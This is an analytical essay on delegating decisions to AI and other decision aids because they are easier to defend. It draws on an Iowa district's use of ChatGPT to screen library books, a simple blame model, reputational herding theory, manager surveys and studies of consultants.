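# Delegating Decisions to AI Because They Are Easier to Defend

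## Accuracy and defensibility: two reasons to follow a decision aid

A decision aid is any outside source of judgment a person can use to make a choice, such as a consultant, a credit score, a statistical model or an AI system. The obvious reason to follow one is accuracy, meaning how often a decision or forecast turns out right, or how good its results are for the organization. Another reason is defensibility, meaning how easily the decider can justify the choice to people who may later question it, whatever its outcome. The two usually go together, because good evidence also makes a good justification. But managers and officials answer to superiors, courts and the public, and they may follow an aid that is easy to defend even when they doubt it is the best guide available. AI systems give new reason to ask why people follow decision aids, since they produce a fluent answer on almost any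 subject at almost no cost.

### The Mason City book list

A school district in northern Iowa gave an unusually frank example in August 2023. That May, the state's governor had signed Senate File 496, which among other things requires school library books to be "age-appropriate" and excludes any book that describes or visually depicts a sex act. Pendharkar (2023), in *An Iowa District Used AI to Figure Out Which Books to Ban*, described the penalties. A first violation brings a written warning to the district or the employee. Anyone the state education department finds to have knowingly broken the law can face a hearing before the board of educational examiners, and then discipline. The law took effect on 1 July 2023 and the penalties on 1 January 2024. The department published a summary of the law but no advice on how to comply with it. In April 2026 a federal appeals court cleared the way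 for the law's enforcement, according to Iowa Public Radio's *Appeals court permits enforcement of 2023 law on school programs, books* (2026).

Mason City's schools have about 3,500 students, nine libraries and hundreds of classroom collections. Bridgette Exman, the assistant superintendent for curriculum and a former English teacher, worked with colleagues to merge several lists of books that people often try to remove from schools. They dropped those challenged for reasons other than sex and kept the titles held in the district's libraries. That left 42 titles, according to King (2023), in *Iowa City schools releases 68 book titles removed from school libraries*, or almost 50, according to Pendharkar. For each title they asked ChatGPT, "Does [book] contain a description or depiction of a sex act?", the wording Exman gave Popular Science in *School district uses ChatGPT to help remove library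 books* (2023). ChatGPT answered yes for 19 books, including Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* and Buzz Bissinger's *Friday Night Lights*, about a Texas high school football team. The district moved all 19 from the shelves into storage.

Exman gave her reasons in a statement published on 11 August in the first news report, *19 books pulled from Mason City school libraries* (Schmidt, 2023). It was "simply not feasible to read every book", she wrote, so the district was using "what we believe is a defensible process". She told Popular Science more bluntly that staff had more important things to do than work out how to protect children from books, but that they had a legal and ethical duty to comply, and the goal "really is a defensible process". In the tool's favor, she said that the question about sex acts was "more objective" than the one about age, that she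 could check some answers against her own reading, and that the district's teacher librarian had found nothing surprising among the 19 books. These are modest claims for ChatGPT's accuracy, whereas she called the process "defensible" in both statements.

Exman mainly meant to defend the teachers, some of whom had asked for a list of books to look for in their classrooms. Pat Hamilton, the superintendent, told Pendharkar that the district removed the books so that teachers could feel protected. In a *New York Times* guest essay published by early September, Exman described a scramble "to provide cover for our teachers". Cover here means the reduction in blame that a decision-maker gets, or expects to get, from following an aid.

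The method was a shaky guide to what is in a book. Staff gave the model titles but no texts, and Willison (2023), a blogger who writes about language models, asked how a model could usefully answer about a book if its training data lacked the full text. The Inquirer's *An Iowa school district used ChatGPT* reports that ChatGPT answered no when a reporter asked it the question about *Friday Night Lights*. The district had screenshots of it answering yes to the same prompt. Popular Science asked a looser question about all 19 titles and got a list that put only four under explicit or sexual content, though the different wording makes that a weak test.

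Bissinger complained to the press that officials should at least read a book before they ban it. Exman reread *Friday Night Lights*, and in late August the district reinstated it along with two novels, Sherman Alexie's *The Absolutely True Diary of a Part-Time Indian* and Lois Duncan's *Killing Mr. Griffin*, The Inquirer reported in *Iowa schools will reverse ‘Friday Night Lights’ ban after backlash* (2023). The other 16 titles stayed out, so by the district's own reckoning three of the 19 yes answers were wrong, or about one in six. Staff had confirmed 13 of the 19 through sources such as Book Looks, a review site that parents run, and had read some or all of the other six. They described no comparable check on the titles that got a no, so the number of misses is unknown. That may hardly matter for the teachers' protection, because a teacher whose shelf held a wrongly cleared book could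 point to the district's screening and say that she did not know.

Exman's essay made a better case for the tool than her statements in August had. She argued that the district had used AI "to try to keep books". By her count, more than 30 titles that staff had feared might be questionable stayed on the shelves, while administrators elsewhere told teachers to take down anything they had not read or could not remember in detail. This argument from accuracy has some merit, since the fair comparison is with what frightened officials would otherwise have done. Urbandale gave its teachers a list of nearly 400 titles, by King's account, before cutting it to 65, as We Are Iowa reported in *As Iowa school district removes more than 300 titles*. Iowa City, where a team of administrators, teachers and librarians reviewed the books, removed 68. Mason City removed 16. However, Marshalltown's list had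 only 20 titles, and a librarian and the director of instruction presented it to the board, according to Bradstream (2023), in *District acts to comply with state law, presents books to ban*. Much of Mason City's restraint also came before it used ChatGPT, when staff confined the review to books that other people had already objected to. And Exman's figure of 30 is right only if the count starts from the longer of the two initial lists, because the shorter one had 42 titles, which leaves 26 after the 16 removals.

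### Who answers to whom, and for what

In economics, an agent makes a decision on behalf of a principal and answers for it. Exman was an agent with several principals. She worked for a school board, under a state rule, in the service of parents and their children, and these parties wanted different things. The district could find no formal challenge by a parent to a library book in 20 years, while the state was threatening discipline over a single passage.

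Defensibility therefore depends on who is asking. The Mason City process was an answer to the education department, but it failed badly as an answer to the public. Strangers left messages on the voice mail of Exman's assistant calling her a Nazi and an idiot. Just Security's *Using AI to Comply With Book Bans Makes Those Laws More Dangerous* treated the case as an example of a wider worry, that AI allows officials to "escape accountability and hide behind a veneer of objectivity and neutrality". The worry is reasonable, but Exman is an odd example because she named the software when reporters asked, defended each step under her own name, and took the blame for the result.

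What an agent has to answer for also matters. Psychologists define accountability as the expectation that one may have to justify one's beliefs, feelings and actions to others, and they usually distinguish two kinds. Under outcome accountability, the agent answers for how a decision turned out, which in Iowa would mean whether a forbidden passage was on a shelf. Under process accountability, the agent answers for how he or she reached the decision. Senate File 496 involves both. Any forbidden book is a violation, but the heavier penalties depend on knowledge, and a documented screening is evidence of what staff knew. Exman's phrase "good faith effort" refers to process accountability. The law judges company directors' business decisions similarly, by whether they made them on an informed basis, in good faith and in the company's interest.

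Experiments give limited support to the hope that people judge better when they must justify their process, which would usually make defensible decisions accurate too. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people made judgments from several cues. Being accountable for the process rather than the outcome improved judgment in the simpler tasks, where each cue counts separately, but not in harder tasks, where the meaning of one cue depends on the others. A later paper, *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*, reports the result stated in its title. Neither paper concerns AI, and laboratory tasks are very different from decisions in a school library, but an agent can evidently meet a demand for good process without judging any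 better.

### Degrees of delegation

A decision aid can give a prediction of what is likely to happen or a recommendation about what to do. ChatGPT's yes was in effect a prediction of what an inspector would find on opening the book. The district's rule turned it into a recommendation to remove the book and dropped the qualifications that came with it. Exman told ABC 6 News, in *Mason City schools using A.I. to comply with state law*, that nearly every answer was a "yes but", with a remark on the scene's literary purpose or context, and that the law did not allow for the "but". When *Education Week* put the 19 titles to ChatGPT, some answers included advice to consult educators or parents before deciding.

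An override is a decision that goes against the aid's recommendation, such as returning *Friday Night Lights* to the shelf. Exman had to reread the book to do that, whereas leaving it in storage would have required nothing of her. An override can also be riskier. The district had a committee procedure for reconsidering books, but Hamilton told Pendharkar that the district would have risked breaking the law by keeping the 19 even if a committee had voted to keep them. Once a yes was on file, anyone who kept the book would also have had trouble claiming not to have known.

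Delegation means letting the aid's output settle the decision, whether formally or by routine approval. It is a matter of degree:

- Information only: the output is one thing among several that a person looks at before deciding. A librarian might ask ChatGPT for a plot summary and then open the book.
- Recommendation: the output points to an action, and a person weighs it and sometimes declines.
- Routine approval: a person still signs, but hardly ever disagrees and has little time or reason to.
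- Automatic rule: the output triggers the action, and nobody considers the single case.

Mason City's rule, as Exman first described it, was close to automatic: "If the answer was yes, the book will be removed". But staff were already making some checks, and by the end of the month the yes answers were serving as recommendations, three of which the district had declined. From outside, it is often hard to tell whether people weigh a recommendation or accept it without scrutiny. A low rate of overrides could mean that people have stopped looking, or that the aid is usually right. The librarian's lack of surprise at the 19 titles is consistent with either explanation.

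Software vendors have since built products around the same problem. After a 2025 Texas law ordered "harmful," "indecent" or "profane" books out of school libraries, at least 150 districts there were using a program called Bookmarked, K-12 Dive reported. Its chief executive, Steve Wandler, says the program only flags titles and staff make the decision, which would make a flag a recommendation at most. He also says the current version does not examine the contents of the books. It compares titles with lists of books banned elsewhere and with bad publicity online. A flag may therefore be a fair prediction of which books will bring complaints, and a district worried about complaints has reason to pay for the program, but a flag is at best indirect evidence of whether a book breaks the law. Wandler says the program appeals to districts because it saves staff time. Kasey Meehan of PEN America,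 a free speech group that opposes the removals, thinks superintendents and principals fear for their jobs and conclude that it is safest to remove the books. If she is right, staff will routinely approve some of the program's recommendations.

### Protection as a motive

Cases like these suggest that people adopt decision aids for protection as well as for accuracy. They also suggest a stronger claim, that protection alone could be enough for people to hand decisions to AI. If so, people would delegate to AI even when its judgment was no better than a human's, as long as it was easier to defend.

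Mason City illustrates the claim but does not prove it. The case is useful because an official said on the record that she wanted a defensible process, which few officials do. But she was also short of time, and a free chatbot would have appealed to anyone in a hurry, even someone who answered to nobody. The shortage of time explains less than it seems to. Nobody could have read every book in nine libraries by the end of August, but the list given to ChatGPT had at most 50 titles, and staff ended up reading parts of several anyway. She also believed the answers were good enough to use. Speed, defensibility and some trust in the answers were all reasons to use ChatGPT, and a single case cannot show how much each contributed.

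If anything, the case suggests that protection alone would not suffice, since the district partly withdrew its delegation within about two weeks, after an author and some reporters made the errors public. Better evidence would come from settings where a person could choose the more accurate option but takes the more defensible one, or where the protection an aid offers changes while its accuracy stays the same. An agent might choose the worse aid because the agent and the principal bear different losses when a decision goes wrong.

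## Why a manager may prefer a less accurate aid

Suppose a manager makes a long series of yes-or-no decisions and answers to her superiors for each one. She is right with probability p, and a decision aid she could follow instead is right with probability q. She receives blame b when she errs on her own judgment and b′ when she errs by following the aid. Blame might mean a reprimand, a lost promotion or an unpleasant committee hearing. The model is only an illustration with invented numbers, but it shows how much accuracy a person might give up for a given reduction in blame.

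### Blame without credit

Leave out, for now, any reward for being right. On her own judgment the manager errs with probability 1 − p, so she expects blame of (1 − p)b per decision. If she follows the aid she expects (1 − q)b′. She prefers the aid when

(1 − q)b′ < (1 − p)b, or equivalently q > 1 − (1 − p)b/b′.

If the blame is the same either way, the condition reduces to q > p, and she follows the aid only when it is more accurate than she is, as her organization would want. Suppose instead that she is right 90% of the time and that following the aid halves the blame for an error, with b = 1 and b′ = 0.5. The threshold is then 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.80, so she prefers any aid that is right more than 80% of the time. Over 100 decisions, an aid that is right 85% of the time would produce 15 errors and 7.5 units of blame, compared with 10 errors and 10 units of blame from her own judgment. The organization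 bears five extra errors, while she receives less blame. If she follows the aid knowing this, she is making a defensive decision, meaning that she chooses an option she thinks is worse for the organization because it protects her.

The ratio of b to b′ determines how many errors the manager will accept from the aid. If the aid halves the blame, she accepts up to twice as many errors as she would make herself, and if it cuts the blame to a third, she accepts up to three times as many. The same multiple applies whatever her skill, but the consequences are worse when the task is hard. If the blame is halved, a manager who is right 98% of the time will accept only an aid that is right more than 96% of the time, while one who is right 75% of the time will accept any aid that is right more than half the time.

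The same arithmetic can lead a manager to reject a good aid. If superiors think it lazy or strange to rely on software, b′ may be larger than b. With b′ at 2, a manager who is right 90% of the time accepts only an aid that is right more than 95% of the time, so she rejects some that would have improved her decisions. Overconfidence has a similar effect, because she compares the aid with the accuracy she believes she has. If she is right 90% of the time but thinks she is right 95% of the time, halving the blame for errors made with the aid lowers her threshold only to 90%, her true accuracy.

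So far she has chosen between the aid and her own judgment for the whole run of decisions. Often she sees the aid's answer first and then has to decide whether to override it. When she and the aid disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. Let r be the chance that the aid is right. If she follows it, she errs with probability 1 − r and suffers b′. If she overrides it, she errs with probability r and suffers b. With b at 1 and b′ at 0.5, following is safer for her whenever r is above one third. She will therefore follow an aid she thinks is probably wrong, unless she is at least two-thirds sure that it is wrong. If her superiors punish a failed override more harshly than an ordinary mistake, say with b at 1.5, she follows the aid whenever r is above one quarter. An Iowa librarian who wanted to keep a book after ChatGPT had answered yes would have been in much the same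 position.

### Credit for success

Managers also get some credit when things go well. Let c be the credit for a success of her own and c′ the credit for a success that she owes to the aid. On her own judgment she now expects pc − (1 − p)b, and with the aid she expects qc′ − (1 − q)b′. She prefers the aid when

q > [b′ + pc − (1 − p)b] / (b′ + c′).

If c is 0.05 and c′ is 0.03, and the other numbers stay the same, the threshold rises from 0.80 to about 0.84. Although a credit of 0.05 is only a twentieth of the blame for an error, it matters because she receives it nine times out of ten. The increase is still less than half of the gap between 0.80 and her own accuracy of 0.90. This case resembles jobs in which people take success for granted and notice failure, such as a benefits officer's or a school librarian's. A bail judge's job comes close too, since a released defendant who commits a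 crime attracts far more notice than one who returns to court.

Now suppose c is 0.20 and c′ is 0.05. On her own judgment she expects 0.18 in credit and 0.10 in blame, a net gain of 0.08. An aid that never made a mistake would bring her only 0.05, so she never delegates, however accurate the aid. A fund manager whose reputation depends on personal brilliance might be in this position. Her organization is worse off, because she would refuse a perfect aid and go on making ten avoidable errors in every hundred decisions. Raising the credit for success is therefore an unreliable cure for defensive delegation, since too small an increase leaves the problem in place and too large an increase leads managers to reject aids that are more accurate than they are.

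### Why managers copy each other

The model assumes that people are blamed less when they follow something other than their own judgment. Economists have a theory of how this could happen even when everyone is rational. It usually starts from John Maynard Keynes's 1936 remark that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, formalized the idea and showed that managers may ignore substantial information of their own and imitate other managers' investments. This is wasteful for society, but it can be rational for managers who care about their reputations in the labor market.

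*Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001) describes two managers, here called Ruth and Maya, who consider the same investment. Each is either able or not, and neither they nor their employers know which. An able manager receives useful evidence about the investment, while a manager who is not able receives noise. If both are able, they see the same evidence. Ruth decides first and follows her evidence. Maya sees what Ruth chose, but not why, before making her own choice. The investment's return then becomes known, whether or not anyone invested, and the employers revise their opinions of both managers. The managers care only about those opinions.

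This example uses invented numbers to show the incentive. Suppose half of all managers are able, so Maya's employers initially give her a 0.50 chance of being able. Able managers' evidence points the right way 70% of the time, and other managers' evidence does so 50% of the time. The investment is as likely to succeed as to fail. If the employers assume Maya's decision honestly reflects her evidence, their estimate changes as follows.

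| Maya's decision | Proves right | Proves wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same as Ruth's | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Opposite to Ruth's | 0.47 | 0.20 |

Two able managers would have seen the same evidence, so a disagreement means that at least one of them is not able. Going against Ruth therefore counts against Maya even when Maya is right. When both are wrong, the employers can suppose that two able managers saw the same misleading evidence, so a shared failure harms Maya's reputation less than a lone one. Here it does no harm at all. Keynes's remark is literally true in this example, since failing with Ruth leaves Maya at 0.53 and succeeding against her leaves Maya at 0.47. If able managers' evidence were right 80% of the time, the order would reverse, with failing together leaving Maya at 0.46 and succeeding alone at 0.53. Failing alone is by far the worst outcome in both versions.

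Suppose Maya's evidence contradicts Ruth's choice. The two pieces of evidence cancel out, so Maya thinks the investment is equally likely to pay or fail. If she acts on her own evidence, she can expect her reputation to end up at 0.33 on average. She copies Ruth instead, because she can then expect 0.58 if her employers take the decision at face value.

Her employers can also work out that Maya would have copied Ruth whatever her own evidence was. They then learn nothing about Maya from her decision and leave her at 0.50. That is still better for her than the 0.33 she would expect from disagreeing openly. Bikhchandani and Sharma write that conformity "preserves the fog" around a manager's ability. They add that Maya's imitation also helps Ruth by giving her cover. In a long line of managers, each one copies the first, so the whole group's decision may rest on one person's evidence.

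Scharfstein and Stein believed that this result depended on able managers making the same mistakes. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2015), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, a comment that first appeared in 2000, showed that herding usually does not require this. In the two-signal version of the model, it is necessary only when the initial odds on the investment have one particular value, at which a manager's evidence reveals nothing about her own ability. In the symmetric case that value is fifty-fifty, as in the example above. If the investment looks a little better than that from the start, Maya has reason to copy Ruth's decision to invest even when their evidence is independent. After Ruth invests, the investment looks likely to succeed, so any evidence against it is probably bad. Less able managers receive more bad evidence, so Maya would look less able if she revealed that hers pointed the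 other way.

A decision aid can take Ruth's place in this argument. If superiors already think the aid is usually right, a manager who disagrees with it will look like the one who is mistaken, and she may prefer to keep quiet. But following the aid protects her only if the people judging her respect it. Nobody would expect able people to agree with a system known to be poor, so failing along with it would be no excuse. The theory therefore fits an aid with a good reputation better than one without, and that reputation may or may not reflect accuracy.

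People also copy each other for honest reasons. In another model that Bikhchandani and Sharma describe, investors care only about making the right choice and decide one after another. A person who sees two predecessors invest does best to invest too, even if her own evidence is against it, because their choices together outweigh it. Everyone after her is in the same position, so the group stops learning. If each person's evidence is right 55% of the time, the group settles on the wrong choice with probability 0.434, hardly better than the 0.45 for a person deciding alone. A fund manager whose pay falls if she does worse than a benchmark also has an incentive to stay close to it, and her employer may have chosen that contract to discourage laziness or incompetence. Bikhchandani and Sharma conclude that trading records can seldom separate these motives. Imitation in a market, or the wide adoption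 of one decision aid, is therefore weak evidence of defensiveness.

*Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* (Yan, 2025) uses a newer model to derive that decision-makers with a high reputation copy others less, because they trust their own information more and a bad outcome hurts them less. The blame model has a similar implication, since a manager demands a more accurate aid when p is higher or b is lower. Both models therefore make the testable prediction that the people most likely to delegate for protection are unsure of their own ability or easy to punish.

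### How often managers admit to defensive decisions

In *C. Y. A* ("cover your ass"), Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018) surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration about how often they make defensive decisions. After explaining what a defensive decision is, they asked how many of each manager's ten most important decisions in the past 12 months "had a defensive component". The average was 2.5. Four in five managers admitted to at least one, and 17% said at least half were defensive. Such decisions were common at every level of the hierarchy.

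The researchers regard these figures as conservative. People tend to underreport conduct that makes them look bad, and bosses emailed the invitation to their subordinates, so a boss who feared the answers could choose not to forward it. But the question may have pushed the figures up. The wording described such decisions as frequent, which makes them easier to admit to. A decision can also have "a defensive component" without being the worse choice. The 2.5 is better read as a rough sign that managers recognize the behavior in themselves than as a count of bad decisions.

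The survey also measured how each manager's team deals with failure. Managers rated eight statements about, for example, whether the team's first response to an error is to look for the person responsible, and whether someone who makes an error would be wise to hide it. Those in teams with a more constructive approach reported fewer defensive decisions. The correlation was −0.31, the strongest of any factor in the study but still moderate. All the factors together, including age, experience and job satisfaction, explained about 13% of the variation between managers. The survey cannot establish that a negative error culture causes defensive decisions, although *Play it safe!* (2019), the Max Planck Society's announcement of the results, describes it as fueling them. Managers who often decide defensively may take a gloomier view of their teams, and the researchers say an experiment would be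 needed to settle the causal question.

*Coping with uncertainty* (Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment that gave scenarios to 315 managers in a large organization. Managers made more defensive decisions when psychological safety, a shared sense that one can admit mistakes without punishment, was low and the leader was also not open and sincere. A sincere leader made up for low safety but brought no further improvement where safety was already high. The researchers present this as causal evidence, but UC Riverside's *Fending for Yourself in the Workplace* (2025), a summary for general readers, objects that the hypotheses seem to concern correlations. Even if the evidence is causal, managers may behave differently in their own workplace than in a described one. The researchers' first estimate is that defensive decisions cost the organization 10.8% of its annual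 revenue in lost opportunities.

In the model, a team that hunts for culprits has a high b. If the team becomes more forgiving and halves the blame for every kind of error, the ratio of b to b′ stays the same, so without credit the manager still accepts any aid that is right more than 80% of the time. With credit of 0.05 and 0.03, the threshold rises from 84% to 87.5%, because credit now matters more relative to blame. To raise the threshold to her own accuracy of 90%, the team would have to cut all blame by nearly two-thirds or reduce how much following the aid protects her from blame.

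This evidence is limited because the German managers protected themselves by giving in to other people, and no decision aid was involved. About 300 of them described a defensive decision, in which they took what they believed was the worse option to protect themselves. In 35% of these examples the motive was to avoid conflict, usually with colleagues or subordinates, and in 19% it was pressure from superiors. Few mentioned legal consequences. One manager kept a senior colleague whom he or she expected to harm the team, and some of the team's services had stalled for 16 months as a result. Another was fairly confident that an outside applicant would do a better job, but hired the internal candidate because superiors wanted it. The paper opens with managers who hire consultants as scapegoats, but the survey did not count such cases. It supports the idea that managers put their own safety ahead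 of the organization's interest, but does not show how often they use an outside adviser to do it.

### Choosing what the audience will accept

Managers know they may have to explain these choices, and this sometimes makes them think harder. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed research on when accountability reduces people's biases, has no effect on them, or makes them worse. Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people are most likely to think carefully and self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify themselves, and when they do not know what their audience thinks. It also helps if the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares about accuracy and about how the person reached the judgment.

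People who know in advance the views of the audience they answer to tend to move toward those views, which saves them the work of thinking the question through. People who have already committed to a position tend to look for arguments that support it. Accountability can therefore make a judgment more careful, but it can also just make the judgment more acceptable to the audience.

Most managers know quite well what their superiors think. If an organization has just paid for an AI system and its leaders speak warmly of it, a manager can guess which decisions will be accepted without questions. *Do the Right Thing* studied account managers, researchers and creative staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement, a task close to their normal work. Accountability could lead them to stress the most objectively accurate information, but it could also lead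 them to stress whatever was acceptable to the groups they felt they answered to. This result differed considerably from what laboratory studies had suggested.

This complicates a popular remedy. Artinger and colleagues recommend rewarding managers for the quality of the process and not for the outcome, which managers cannot control. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a review chapter, describes the benefits that experiments have found in process accountability, as well as blind spots in that research. One risk is specific to decision aids. If reviewers ask only whether a manager followed a recognized procedure, consulting a reputable aid may count as the procedure, and an error made with it then brings hardly any blame. With b′ at 0.1, the manager who is right 90% of the time would accept an aid that was almost always wrong. No real reviewer would tolerate that for long, so the model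 is too simple here.

### What the model assumes

The model requires b′ to be smaller than b, meaning that blame can be shifted from the person to the aid. If observers blame people just as much for following a machine, the manager goes back to choosing the more accurate option. Experiments on how observers assign blame are directly relevant to this condition.

It also assumes that superiors don't recognize when a manager is using a worse aid to avoid blame, since b′ stays the same however bad the aid is. A superior who knew that the aid erred twice as often as the manager could treat her reliance on it as a mistake in itself and blame her in full, which would bring the threshold back to 90%. But superiors can seldom make this comparison. They can count the aid's errors, but they also need the manager's own answers to the same questions, and she stops giving those once she delegates. An organization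 could get this information by having managers write down their own decisions on a sample of cases before they see the aid's.

Knowing the motive may not be enough either. In Scharfstein and Stein's model, the employers understand that Maya copies Ruth, but they learn nothing about her ability from it, so they have no grounds for marking her down. To change her behavior, they would have to reward her for disagreeing when her evidence warranted it and accept that she would sometimes be wrong on her own. Superiors may not want to do that, because they are agents too. A department head who approved the aid and answers for it to a board or a minister may gain the same cover from it as the manager does, and would then have little reason to ask how often it is wrong.

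## Consultants as expertise and as cover

People who expect AI to spread because it makes decisions easier to defend often cite consultants as the precedent. Until recently nobody could check on a large scale whether managers hire consultants for that reason, because consulting firms rarely disclose their clients and clients rarely announce what they bought.

### Three accounts of what clients buy

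In *What Does Consulting Do?*, Bijnens, Jäger and Schoefer (2025) sort the existing views of consulting into three groups and stress that more than one can be true of the same project.

On the know-how account, consultants bring in methods that work elsewhere, and the client then does things it would not otherwise have done. Economists who study management practices tend to hold this view and support it with randomized trials. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that consulting raised productivity by 17% in Indian manufacturing plants, and in a similar trial among small and medium-sized firms in Mexico, the gain was about 27%. If this account is right, productivity should rise after the consultants come, and the client should show signs of reorganization.

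On the validation account, managers hire consultants at least partly for cover. They have already made a decision and want an outsider to endorse it. Bijnens and colleagues trace this view to the organizational theorist Jeffrey Pfeffer and to Christopher McKenna, a historian of the consulting industry. It predicts that consultants let managers do something they could not otherwise have done, or reduce the conflict over something they would have done anyway.

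On the redistribution account, consultants help managers or owners take a larger share of the firm's income from workers, or help managers take it from owners. Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington argue along these lines in a 2023 book, and McKenna has made a similar case. If this account is right, hiring consultants should lower wages and workers' share of income.

In June and July 2025 the researchers asked 70 academics in economics, management and finance, and 37 current or former consultants, how much they agreed with a statement of each view. The figures below are the shares who agreed or strongly agreed.

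| Account | Academics | Consultants |
|---|---|---|
| Know-how | 51% | 79% |
| Validation | 64% | 52% |
| Redistribution | 45% | 10% |

Academics favored validation most, and about half of the consultants accepted it too, even though the statement was strongly worded. It described consultants as "usually mainly" helping to push through choices that managers wanted to make anyway. One consultant wrote that firms use consultants to reach agreed conclusions faster and "sell them more convincingly to stakeholders". Another respondent said that consultants solve problems that are too political to solve internally. However, only 37 consultants responded, and the answers are opinions about the industry, not a count of projects.

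### What happened to Belgian firms

Belgian companies that pay value-added tax must report their annual sales to each corporate customer, above a small minimum. Bijnens and colleagues used these records to see which firms paid the ten largest strategy and management consultancies between 2002 and 2023, and how much. They left out the Big Four accounting firms, which earn most of their money from audit and tax work, and clients that were banks or government bodies. The remaining clients were mostly very large companies. Firms at the top and bottom in profitability, or in output relative to all inputs, were more likely to hire consultants than those in the middle.

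The researchers then defined the start of a major engagement as a year when a firm spent at least €50,000 on consulting and at least three times its average for the previous three years. They could follow 296 such firms for four years before and after. On average these firms spent about €600,000 on consulting in the first year, roughly 3% of their wage bill, and fewer than 40% were still paying for it a year later.

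The researchers used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change among clients with the change over the same period among firms that never hired any of the ten consultancies. Comparing only clients before and after they hired consultants would mix the effect of consulting with everything else that changed in those years. Because the typical client had about 90 full-time employees and the typical non-client had two or three, ordinary firms would make a poor comparison. So for each sector and year, the researchers built a weighted average of non-clients whose results had moved in parallel with the clients' results beforehand. Any gap that opened afterward is the estimated effect.

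Over the year of the engagement and the four years after it, clients' value added per worker was 3.6% higher on average, and their average wages were 2.7% higher. Employment was about 2.5% lower and revenue about 1% higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. Dismissals rose slightly. Clients did not close more sites, and they relied less on temporary agency workers. Workers' share of value added did not fall, and profitability did not clearly change.

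These results count against the redistribution account, at least for the average client, but less firmly than the wage figure suggests. Average pay also rises when lower-paid people leave, and the researchers cannot rule out that this explains part of the increase. The support for the know-how account is moderate. The 3.6% estimate has a standard error of 1.8 points, so it only just passes the usual test of significance, and output relative to all inputs showed no clear average gain. In the abstract listed by the National Bureau of Economic Research, Bijnens and colleagues describe their findings as "validating" the view that consulting raises productivity, but in the version dated 5 August 2025 they call them only "more consistent with" it.

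The gains were larger among firms that were less productive to begin with. One would expect this if consultants teach firms things, since these firms have the most to learn. It would also explain why the effect is so much smaller than in India and Mexico. But less productive firms may also be the ones whose managers have put off the most unpopular decisions.

### Useful cover

Because of that second possibility, the Belgian results cannot rule out validation. Suppose a company's managers know that a department is overstaffed but expect a fight with the staff or the board if they say so. They hire consultants, who recommend the cut. Employment falls a little, dismissals rise a little, and output per worker goes up. The tax records would look the same if the consultants had discovered the overstaffing themselves. To distinguish these cases, a researcher would need to know what the managers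 had planned before the consultants arrived, which tax records don't contain.

Cover in this case helps the organization, whereas the manager in the earlier model used it to get away with a worse aid. It can correct a manager's excessive caution, but too much of it makes her too willing to take risks, as another invented example shows. Suppose a staff cut gains the firm 10 if it works and loses it 5 if it fails. Leaving aside the consultant's fee, the firm benefits on average whenever the chance of success is above one third. The manager who orders the cut gets 1 unit of credit if it works and 4 units of blame if it fails, so without cover she goes ahead only when the chance of success is above 80%. If a consultant's endorsement halves the blame, her threshold falls to 67%, and the firm gets some good cuts that she would have avoided. If the endorsement removes nine-tenths of the blame, her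 threshold falls to 29%, and she will order some cuts that are bad for the firm.

Another weakness, which Bijnens and colleagues acknowledge repeatedly, is that firms did not receive consultants at random. A company might hire them just as a new chief executive arrives with plans to reorganize, and it might have improved without them. Researchers usually look for this problem by checking whether the two groups were already diverging before the event, but this method chose comparison firms so that they would not diverge beforehand. The measured gain may therefore come partly from consulting and partly from whatever led firms to seek it. The researchers also declined to estimate whether the consulting was worth what clients paid.

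### Pension funds and the advisers who pick their managers

The quality of strategy advice is hard to measure, but an investment consultant's fund recommendations can be checked against the funds' later returns. Pension plans, endowments and foundations, known in the literature as plan sponsors, pay these consultants to shortlist managers to invest their money. *Picking winners* (Jenkinson, Jones and Martinez, 2013), a working paper published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2016, used annual surveys of consultants from 1999 to 2011 and matched their recommendations of actively managed US stock funds with the funds' size and returns. The consultants surveyed in 2011 had about 90% of the world market.

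When a further third of the consultants recommended a fund, it grew by about 10%, or $0.8 billion, within a year. The researchers allowed for past returns, fund size and volatility, which might have attracted the money anyway.

The recommended funds did no better than the rest. When the calculation ignores fund size, they returned 7.13% a year before fees, one percentage point less than the funds that no consultant recommended. Consultants favored big funds, which tend to earn less, and this explains the shortfall. Once the researchers adjusted for size, the two groups performed about equally, so clients had no visible return on the fee. Many of the other funds may have been too small or too new for a pension plan to use, so the researchers also compared funds that were gaining recommendations with funds that were losing them. Some consultant had considered each of these funds suitable, and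 the gainers did no better. CFA Institute's *Picking Winners* (2017), a summary of the published article for investment professionals, reports the same main findings. The findings cover one kind of asset, in a market where beating the average is especially hard, and consultants may do better elsewhere.

The consultants gave past returns little weight in their recommendations. Moving a fund from the bottom to the top of the ranking by past returns added only about half a recommendation a year, out of a possible 29 or so, while a similar move in the consultants' ratings of qualities such as a capable portfolio manager and a consistent investment philosophy added about six. These ratings may be sincere attempts to spot talent that past returns do not reveal. They also give sponsors a story to tell a committee, and Jenkinson and colleagues suggest that sponsors may value a "narrative" with which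 to explain their choices. Consultants may want protection too. The researchers suggest that one reason consultants prefer big funds may be a belief that a large, well-known manager will be easier to justify afterward.

### Do sponsors know?

Jenkinson and colleagues give three possible reasons why sponsors keep following advice that does not improve returns. Sponsors may value the reassurance of a trusted adviser, they may use the advice as a shield when they have to account for their decisions, or they may not know that it adds nothing, since consultants do not publish their past recommendations. Only the second is cover in the strict sense. To support it, the researchers cite earlier work by Amit Goyal and Sunil Wahal, who found that sponsors more exposed to bad publicity were more likely to use consultants. In that study, 82% of public plans used one, compared with half of corporate plans.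 However, Goyal and Wahal also found that larger sponsors used consultants less, presumably because they had experts of their own, which suggests that sponsors also use consultants for their expertise.

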